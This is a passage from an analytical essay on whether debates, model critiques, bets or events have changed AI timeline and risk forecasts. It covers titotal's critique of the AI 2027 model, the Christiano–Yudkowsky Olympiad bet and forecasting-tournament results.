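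The results of a test at Epoch AI supported the skeptics. Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) asked leading AI models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The comparison so far covers only one technique, so results for others could be quite different.

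### How much is an agreement on policy worth?

In the 2024 podcast, Narayanan predicted that he and Kokotajlo would find it easier to agree on policy than on the facts. Kokotajlo called this "quite a bold claim", because they disagreed so widely about how powerful the technology would become. He then proposed laws requiring companies to report their progress towards AGI, and Narayanan strongly supported them. The later joint article contained more agreement of this kind.

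Narayanan and Kapoor think agreeing on policy is more important than sharing beliefs. They argue that even the easy measures will be very hard to put into practice, and that if the two camps can't achieve those together, there is little hope for the radical measures that some people want.

The two sides may have agreed only on policies that required little concession from either, since they already shared many of them. AI as Normal Technology, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, listed "no regret" policies that would help whatever happens with AI. They included transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, legal protection for researchers and more technical expertise in government, all of which reappear in the joint article. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they hoped people with very different beliefs could agree on these policies. That summer, the AI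 Futures Project replied that many of the policies mirrored its own, and described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

The joint article leaves out the policies on which the two sides conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favor openly released models and more competition, and oppose export controls and licenses for building powerful AI, because they think concentrating the technology in a few hands makes society more fragile. The AI Futures Project would regulate the leading companies and seek treaties between countries. It had warned that trade-offs would remain even after everyone adopted the win-win measures, and people would then have to decide how seriously to take the worst outcomes. Forecasts matter again for that decision, because someone who gives superintelligence a 1% chance will accept much smaller sacrifices to prevent a disaster than someone who gives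 it 50%.

Still, a policy that is easy to agree on can be hard to achieve. In the joint article, the two camps call for companies to quickly share information about the latest AI abilities with the public. A year later, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors, as Salvaggio notes. The agreement will have been worthwhile if the two camps can get such information released by asking for it together. But it is weak evidence that either side persuaded the other, because both wanted this information before they met.

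The two sides may also be starting to agree on restricting some AI development, which would be a larger concession for Narayanan. In 2025 he and Kapoor approved of regulators who focused on how people use AI and mostly left its development alone. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, is arguably a much better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. A rule against closing that loop would restrict development and address the step that the *AI 2027* team fears most. Narayanan did not say what the rule should be, and he still thought that the bottlenecks to superintelligence were external. He was commenting on a chart that Anthropic had just published, showing how much of the company's research AI was doing, and he did not credit his debates with Kokotajlo.

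## Do bets and detailed critiques of a model move forecasts more than debates?

A detailed critique can move a forecast further than a debate usually does, but mainly by finding mistakes the forecaster accepts as mistakes. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the computer model behind *AI 2027*. Fixing one error titotal found moved the model's median date by nine months, and corrections from all sources moved it by more than two years. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, pushed back his own AGI forecast by two years, partly because of these corrections. Bets seem to have done less. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, lost a well-known bet to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2025, but neither is known to have changed his broader forecasts because of it.

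### titotal's objections

The model estimates when a leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions uses a measure from METR called the time horizon. An AI with a time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people an hour. The best AI of early 2025 had a time horizon of 15 minutes, and the model extends the trend in time horizons to the level a superhuman coder would need. Lifland estimated that level at ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic estimated it at a month and a half.

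The objection that drew the most attention, from titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, was about the shape of the growth curve. The model gave 45% weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and so on. Even infinitely many doublings then take a finite time:

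4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. That happens even sooner when the model includes AI's help with AI research. A Reddit user reran the simulation starting at 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, though, presumably because the other simulations used slower growth.

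titotal also thought that the team had given little reason to expect this curve, and that one of its reasons pointed the other way. The team had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if older models waited longer for release, the real gaps between models were longer than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looked. Lifland agreed and dropped the argument.

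The model assumed that AI made research about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025. Running it backwards was also a problem, because the same formula gave about 0.6 times as fast for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic estimated that AI had sped up progress in AI methods by 3% to 30%.

titotal fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of only a few months. Since the data could not settle which was right, the forecast depended on the team's judgment about the curve's shape.

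### What the team conceded

In late 2025, the AI Futures Project published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which traced the impossible figure for 2022 to a mistake in the code. As AI improves, the model gradually raises the research speed from 1.1 times normal to 8.5 times. At the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The corrected formula never falls below 1, and it makes AI much less helpful in the middle years, so the superhuman coder arrives nine months later.

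The team also admitted that a graph it had shared widely did not come from the model. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo had posted new METR results on this graph as weak support for their forecast. The team argues in its reply that the mistake hurt its case, because the model's typical path rose more slowly in 2025 than the curve on the graph, so the new results would have looked even better beside it. That may be true, but readers had still been judging the forecast by a curve the model did not produce.

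The team responded to the nanosecond example by saying that nobody should change the starting point alone. If growth is superexponential, an AI with such a tiny time horizon would be much earlier on the curve, where growth is slower, so its first doubling should take far longer than 4.5 months. This is a good answer, but it leaves the date very sensitive to how quickly the doublings shorten, which the original model fixed at 10%. At 8%, the median the team chose for its next model, the sum above comes to 56 months instead of 45.

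The two sides did not agree on the shape of the curve. titotal doubted that long tasks are relatively easy to learn, since AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short projects than for year-long ones. After more thought, the team decided that it had given superexponential growth too little weight at 45%. It argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. It also argued that long projects all use the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns them for one long project can use them on longer ones.

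The argument from infinity shows at most that growth must speed up eventually, not that this happens before AI becomes a superhuman coder. The team had said so in its original write-up. Lifland guesses, from his own experience of coding, that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months.

### How far the forecasts moved

| Forecast | Before | After |
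|---|---|---|
| Model's median date for a superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2029 |
| Model's chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 | About 55% | About 30% |
| Lifland's own median for AGI | 2031 (April 2025) | 2033 (July 2025) |

The first two rows use Lifland's estimates in the time-horizon version of the model and include every correction. titotal's nine months are about a third of the 27-month shift. Another critic, Peter Johnson, also found problems. Lifland had released an updated model with later dates shortly before titotal's critique came out. The Project had offered rewards for finding errors and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

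The fall from 55% to 30% is a change of about 1.05 in log-odds, more than the AI experts' median moved during the 2022 tournament. However, those figures are the model's output, and Lifland had always put his own dates later because he thought the model might be missing something. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he attributes his two-year change to the corrections and to "downlift", evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. titotal's critique therefore probably accounts for well under the full two years.

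Still, Lifland changed his mind about the critique. On the day it appeared, he replied that it was not strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly, but he later edited his reply to say that it plausibly would.

The Project's record of its past forecasts also contains a good example of an argument moving a forecast without any public dispute. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028, mainly, he said, because an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him. They listed the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing real work at an AI company, and estimated how long each would take to close. Kokotajlo added that he was probably open to the argument because of events, such as slower gains from training ever-larger models. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi attributes the move to events after *AI 2027* came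 out, but according to the record, Kokotajlo changed his forecast two months before it was published.

These exchanges were about something much more specific than the debates between Kokotajlo and Narayanan, which changed neither man's dates. Anyone could run the code, and once titotal had shown that it gave an absurd answer for 2022, nobody could attribute the difference to worldview. Such errors can be very large. In its reply, the Project mentions an earlier model of AI progress, by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which fixing some key estimates seems to move the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

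We can't tell whether titotal and the team converged, because titotal gave no forecast. titotal explained that any alternative model would probably be shaky too, and that a precise date would only encourage overconfidence. Lifland objected that titotal's probability of AGI by 2030 matters a great deal, for example to someone deciding whether to go to law school. A person who ignores AGI because the models are poor is in effect assuming it is far away.

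They also disagreed about how much a flawed model is worth. titotal had seen people base life decisions on *AI 2027* and thought a "shoddy toy model" could not justify doing so. The team replied that the alternative was intuition alone, and that intuition plus a model was better. One reader's response, *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, praised titotal's technical work but found the philosophical conclusions overconfident. A rough model can improve on a guess if people remember that it is rough, but presenting it with a page of graphs makes that harder. Lifland and titotal did agree that people should avoid plans that would turn out very badly if their timeline was wrong.

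### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at length in late 2021 about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Christiano expected a gradual change. He defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, according to *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*. Yudkowsky expected AI to become dangerous with much less warning.

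Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano did not expect that to happen before the dangerous period either. He was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world ended. They eventually agreed to bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

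Christiano published the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would reach the gold-medal standard under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that. They bet no money, only what Christiano called "epistemic credit".

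In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced an AI system that had scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule.

Suppose an observer had thought in 2022 that the two men were equally likely to have the right view. Bayes' rule gives the observer's new opinion:

| Result | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Observer's trust in Yudkowsky afterwards |
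|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 67% |
| AI doesn't win gold | 92% | 84% | 48% |

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so it moves the observer's odds from even to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor. Christiano called this "1 bit" of credit. Raising the observer's trust in Yudkowsky from 50% to 95% would take more than four independent wins of this size. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and Yudkowsky won because he had given it the higher probability.

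Even doubling the odds is probably too much. One commenter suggested multiplying them by about 1.05 instead, because neither man had spent much time on the question. That would move the observer only from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely agreed, writing that the bet compared a few hours of each person's thinking, which is poor evidence about whose general view of AI is right, and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

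Christiano said beforehand how a win for Yudkowsky would change his own forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden, very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. That one contest would move his 2040 forecast by 0.69 in log-odds, about as much as the AI experts' forecasts shifted in the 2022 tournament. He added that he would move somewhat less if AI won gold in only some years and never solved the hardest problems, which is what happened.

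According to a commenter on his post, Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved "yes". There is no known statement from him on whether he made the changes he had promised, or from Yudkowsky on what he learned. The promise may have mattered less by the time of the result, because three years of other AI news had come out. As Mowshowitz remarked in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), many people by then put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 far above 40%.

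### Why the result settled so little

The wording caused arguments even though the two men were on good terms and had tried to be exact. On the prediction site Manifold, traders on the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* disputed whether a new AI model could win by solving the 2024 problems. Some thought it could if the model had never seen them. Others pointed out that the terms required an AI built before the contest, so that it could not have trained on the answers. Christiano eventually ruled that only the 2025 contest still counted. Yudkowsky had also spoken of the technical ability existing "by end of 2025", which could have allowed several more months if the July result had been close.

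Luck also affected the result, because each contest has only six problems and some years include several that suit computers. Christiano had raised his probability because AI would get four tries and needed only one easy year. After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With slightly different problems and equally capable AI, Christiano might have won the bet.

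Mowshowitz thought the outcome was ambiguous, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, and it didn't. But Christiano had chosen gold as the main question and put a probability on it, so it is fair to count the result as a loss for him.

The bet was also only loosely related to the original argument. Christiano warned in 2022 that it was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete, because few people had been working on automated proofs. A surprise in that field was compatible with gradual change in the rest of the economy. He and Yudkowsky had more important disagreements, but couldn't turn any of them into a question that would resolve in time.

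People who hadn't bet could interpret the result to suit their existing views even more easily. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, pointed out that OpenAI's system had scored only slightly better than Google DeepMind's more specialized system the year before, and that OpenAI had shown no direct evidence that its system was more general. The objection was reasonable at the time, but it meant the medal gave him little reason to change his mind. Mikhail Samin, by contrast, had bet in 2023 that AI would probably win gold by 2027. After the result, he mentioned that he was just as confident that AI would kill everyone, though being right about the Olympiad is very weak evidence for that.

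### Bets about the end of the world

Skeptics sometimes offer to bet on the larger question instead. Under a forum post about *AI 2027*, one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The commenter accepted that the bet would not suit people who are certain that doom or utopia will soon follow AGI, but called that an extreme view.

The bet can be a bad one even for someone who isn't certain, though. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, and that money will be useless in half of those cases. At even odds, a $10,000 bet on AGI gives them a 30% chance of winning money they can use and a 40% chance of losing, so its expected value is −$1,000. They should refuse, even though they think they would probably win. So turning down such offers doesn't show that worried people disbelieve their own forecasts.

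One way around this is for the skeptic to pay now and the worried person to repay a larger sum later if AGI has not arrived. That makes the bet a kind of loan, and a bank may offer better terms. The commenter answered that people should borrow from banks for as long as that is worthwhile and then take the bet too. But then the decision also depends on how much the person needs cash today, so accepting or refusing is weaker evidence of their timeline.

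## Have events moved forecasts more than arguments?

Events have moved AI timelines further than arguments have, sometimes by years within a few months. It is much less clear whether events have changed anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because the forecasters who publish regular updates mostly update their timelines. In some cases, an event mattered because the forecaster already had a way to interpret it from an earlier argument.

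### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed record. It lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median forecasts for AGI, usually with a reason for each change. In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022 because he had badly underestimated AI's progress on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 it was 2038, probably because of faster progress such as GPT-4, and perhaps also because he was still adjusting to a similar change in Cotra's forecast.

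Those two changes make up 22 of the 29 years by which Lifland's date had moved by April 2025. The other seven are due more to the time he spent around people with shorter timelines and, later, to early versions of the *AI 2027* model, which gave earlier dates than he had expected. Counting in years understates these influences, since in the second half of 2024 alone his date went from 11 years away to about seven and a half. This division is rough because Lifland has forgotten exactly why he made two of the changes.

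In 2020, Kokotajlo's date moved from about 2050 early in the year to 2030 in November. OpenAI released GPT-3 between the two forecasts, but the record doesn't include a reason for the change. The two dates aren't quite comparable, because the Project inferred the first from a 40% forecast for 2040, and the second was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

Since *AI 2027* came out, both men have moved their dates for AGI later and then earlier again. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

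| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the *AI 2027* model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from a new model |
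| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding |

Arguments and events are hard to separate in the 2025 rows. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt reasoned from what that year's models could do. He calculated that if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 170 days, AI would be about four years away from doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. So the conversation that changed Kokotajlo's forecast was an argument about recent events.

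The reasons for the April 2026 change are clearer. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both men moved their AGI medians about 18 months earlier, mainly because new models had kept improving quickly. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an *automated coder* would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

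By August, the medians for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for their colleague Brendan Halstead, and January 2030 for Lifland. In that month's update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also described a simple method that shows how much one person's trust in others can matter. Let *u* be how many times faster AI makes programmers today, *U* the speedup that an automated coder would bring, and *d* the number of months in which *u* − 1 doubles. Then

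months until an automated coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo set *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and the doubling time, *d*, at five months. These values gave 4.25 doublings over about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months. He chose five partly in deference to his colleagues Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the true figure was longer. With 3.6 months, the date would have been about six months earlier, in late November 2027.

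The August update also changed the question slightly. From then on, the forecasts assumed that AI development would go as fast as was technically feasible. The team had previously left this unclear, so the new assumption may explain a small part of any later shortening of the forecast timelines.

### The November 2026 update

On November 10, 2026, the team moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

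They named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason. METR thought that progress there had doubled in speed and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The team concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

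The team then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for replacing the best human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

This is a very large change to rest mainly on one report about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI's share was 80% throughout that range, AI was multiplying the pace of progress by between 1.2 and 2.4. The low end is no higher than the figure the team assumed for May 2026 in its calculations, so the true figure could be much less surprising than 1.7.

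The update also reversed the result of earlier, careful modeling. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put fully automated coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model did, in significant part because the team had come to expect less help from AI before that point. METR's report gave evidence on this question, and it supported expecting more help. If the new dates are right, the team's improvements to its model in late 2025 made its forecast less accurate.

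### Sentinel and Christiano

In late April 2026, Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, published five forecasters' median dates for the arrival of AI that is much better than the best human at every mental task. The forecasters assumed that nobody deliberately slowed AI down and that no catastrophe came first. Their dates were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so the group's median was 2031.

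*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article about signs that AI is speeding up research, reports that the median had moved to about 2028 by November. If the same five people answered, at least three of them must have moved to about 2028 or earlier. That is a broader change than in the 2023 collaboration, where one person could move a group's median. But the two forecasters who had said 2038 and 2050 may not have moved at all.

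Christiano's timelines have shortened even more. In 2022 he said that an Olympiad gold medal might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Spread evenly over the 15 years after the medal, 40% is about 3% a year. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a single year if developers did not slow down. Superintelligence is more demanding than transformative AI, so this comparison understates the change.

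Christiano had therefore changed his forecast by much more than he had said the medal would justify. He told Patel that he had been thinking about the possibility of very powerful AI "especially over the last few weeks", and they discussed METR's finding later in the interview. This suggests that recent events influenced him more than the lost bet did, though his views may have been changing gradually since 2022.

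He also said the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. His 2022 statement was about dates and the speed of change, so it has no figure to compare with this one.

### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts scored

These forecasters all follow AI closely, and most of them expected fast progress early on. The 2022 tournament provides a check on a broader group, because participants forecast several AI results that have since come in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

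| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too slow, and the superforecasters were slower.

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. For an observer who trusted the two groups equally in 2022, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor if the results were independent. They are far from independent, since the rapid improvement of language models explains most of them, so the reasonable odds are much closer to what one result alone would justify.

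The experts had also expected more change in climate technology than the superforecasters had, but there the experts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Their forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was 60 times too high, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters. So the experts' advantage on AI may partly reflect a general expectation that technology moves quickly.

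The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on near-term AI and were also more worried, with a median forecast for extinction by AI about eight times as high. Their better results are not enough to conclude that events have supported the higher number. The institute found almost no correlation between individuals' accuracy on the short-run questions and their forecasts of long-run risk. That test covered all 38 resolved questions, including ones on nuclear weapons and carbon capture, so it is weak evidence on whether accuracy on *AI* goes with better judgment about AI risk, and a handful of AI results would be too few to settle it.

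The institute compared these scores with the risk forecasts from 2022 and did not report new risk forecasts. The exercise therefore shows that the superforecasters should have been surprised about AI, but not whether the surprise made any of them more worried about extinction. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

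### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

Superforecasters have changed their views on a related question. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how it asked the panel in summer 2025, and again in June 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040.

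Among superforecasters who answered both times, the most common view in 2025 was that AI would most likely be "technology of the decade" (38%). A year later, the most common view was "technology of the century" (43%). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the share of experts choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

This is better evidence than a comparison of two different surveys, because the same people answered the same question. LEAP is a survey, not a debate, so events are the most likely reason for the change, though panelists had surely read arguments about AI as well. The superforecasters still did not expect what the AI Futures Project expects, and even the panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The repeated question was about how important AI will be, so someone could come to think that AI will be the technology of the century and still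 consider extinction as unlikely as before.

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts with events. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated 18 months of progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, and thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

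Todd's own forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for the error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also overlooked that, on a steadily improving curve, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Events led him to correct both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

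The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and independent mathematicians confirmed an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The skeptics of 2023 had done better than most, giving it a 20% chance by 2030, but they had also said the result would hardly affect their view of the risk.

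Todd's comparison covers only 18 months of unusually fast progress, when anyone who always expects AI to improve quickly would look accurate. He also says most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment so far. People like Narayanan and Kapoor would point to that part of the record.

*AI 2027* was also too slow in at least one respect. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month.

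### Earlier dates and higher risk

A much earlier date for powerful AI need not mean a much higher risk by 2100. If an AI catastrophe requires AI that outperforms humans, then

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(such AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, given such AI)

In 2023 the two groups already put the first factor at 88% and 90%. Raising it to 100% would move the concerned group's final median only from 20% to about 23%, and the skeptics' from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Any larger change has to come from the second factor, for example because people have less time to prepare or AI has more years to do harm before 2100.

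Earlier dates for AGI could multiply a superforecaster's risk estimate several times and still leave it well below the AI experts' 3%. When the organizers told superforecasters after the tournament to assume AGI by 2070, their median forecast for extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to 1%.

News can also shorten timelines while reducing worry. In spring 2023, when many people thought AI was speeding up, the concerned participants who cited policy news lowered their risk forecasts.

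Forecasts of risk over the next year depend much more on when superintelligence is expected than forecasts for the whole century do. A forecaster who decides that superintelligence could arrive in 2027 instead of 2035 must move some of the risk into 2027, even if the total for the century stays the same. Christiano's 10% is a forecast for the next year, so it doesn't show whether he now thinks humanity is less likely to survive the century than he did in 2022.

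The AI Futures Project's November update has the same limitation. The team calls for AI companies to urgently pause or slow down, because it thinks they are not on track to make such an AI safe. But the update's new evidence is mostly about when that AI will arrive, with very little about whether it will be harder to control than people thought.

### Does argument work with a delay?

People who value debate can reply that an argument about what a future event would mean may change nobody's forecast today, but people who heard it will know what to conclude when the event happens.

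Kokotajlo applies a version of this method to his own forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, he writes a detailed scenario, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and then adjusts his dates for how fast they are moving. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and placed the arrival of an automated coder about 1.75 years later. In August 2026 the team judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive after 1.75/0.75, or about 2.3 years, in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

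The November update also depended on earlier argument. To turn METR's figure into a date, the team needed a model of how AI speeds up AI research, and critics such as titotal had spent months arguing about that kind of model. Similarly, Erdil could see that he had been wrong about what AI companies would earn because he had written down his expectations in 2023. Patel needed an argument about why mathematics resembles AI research before AI's proofs could change his mind about superintelligence.

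But people have often predicted their own reactions poorly. In 2023 several concerned participants reacted to policy news of a kind they had expected to matter little. Christiano changed his forecast much more than he had said he would after a gold medal, though he had years of other evidence by then. The AI Futures Project's model showed what a 1.7-fold speedup would imply, but it had also predicted that such a speedup was very unlikely. In November Lifland and colleagues could not yet say with confidence why the model had been wrong, which is a reason to be careful with the dates it now gives.

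Arguments made before events happen seem to matter mainly because they shape which events a person counts as evidence. That would explain how Patel and Erdil could draw different conclusions from the same mathematical results. It would also explain why the 2023 collaboration could be useful later even though it changed little at the time, since it recorded what each participant expected to learn from 37 possible events.

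A better test of the delay may already be possible. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to forecast AI acceleration and its effects on society, assuming several hypothetical results from measurements of AI's ability to do AI research. People disagreed so much about what such measurements meant that METR wanted to know how they would interpret them. METR's 2026 report on Anthropic provides actual evidence on the same subject. Asking those 18 people again, alongside similar people who had never made conditional forecasts, would show whether thinking about the evidence beforehand changes how people respond when it arrives.
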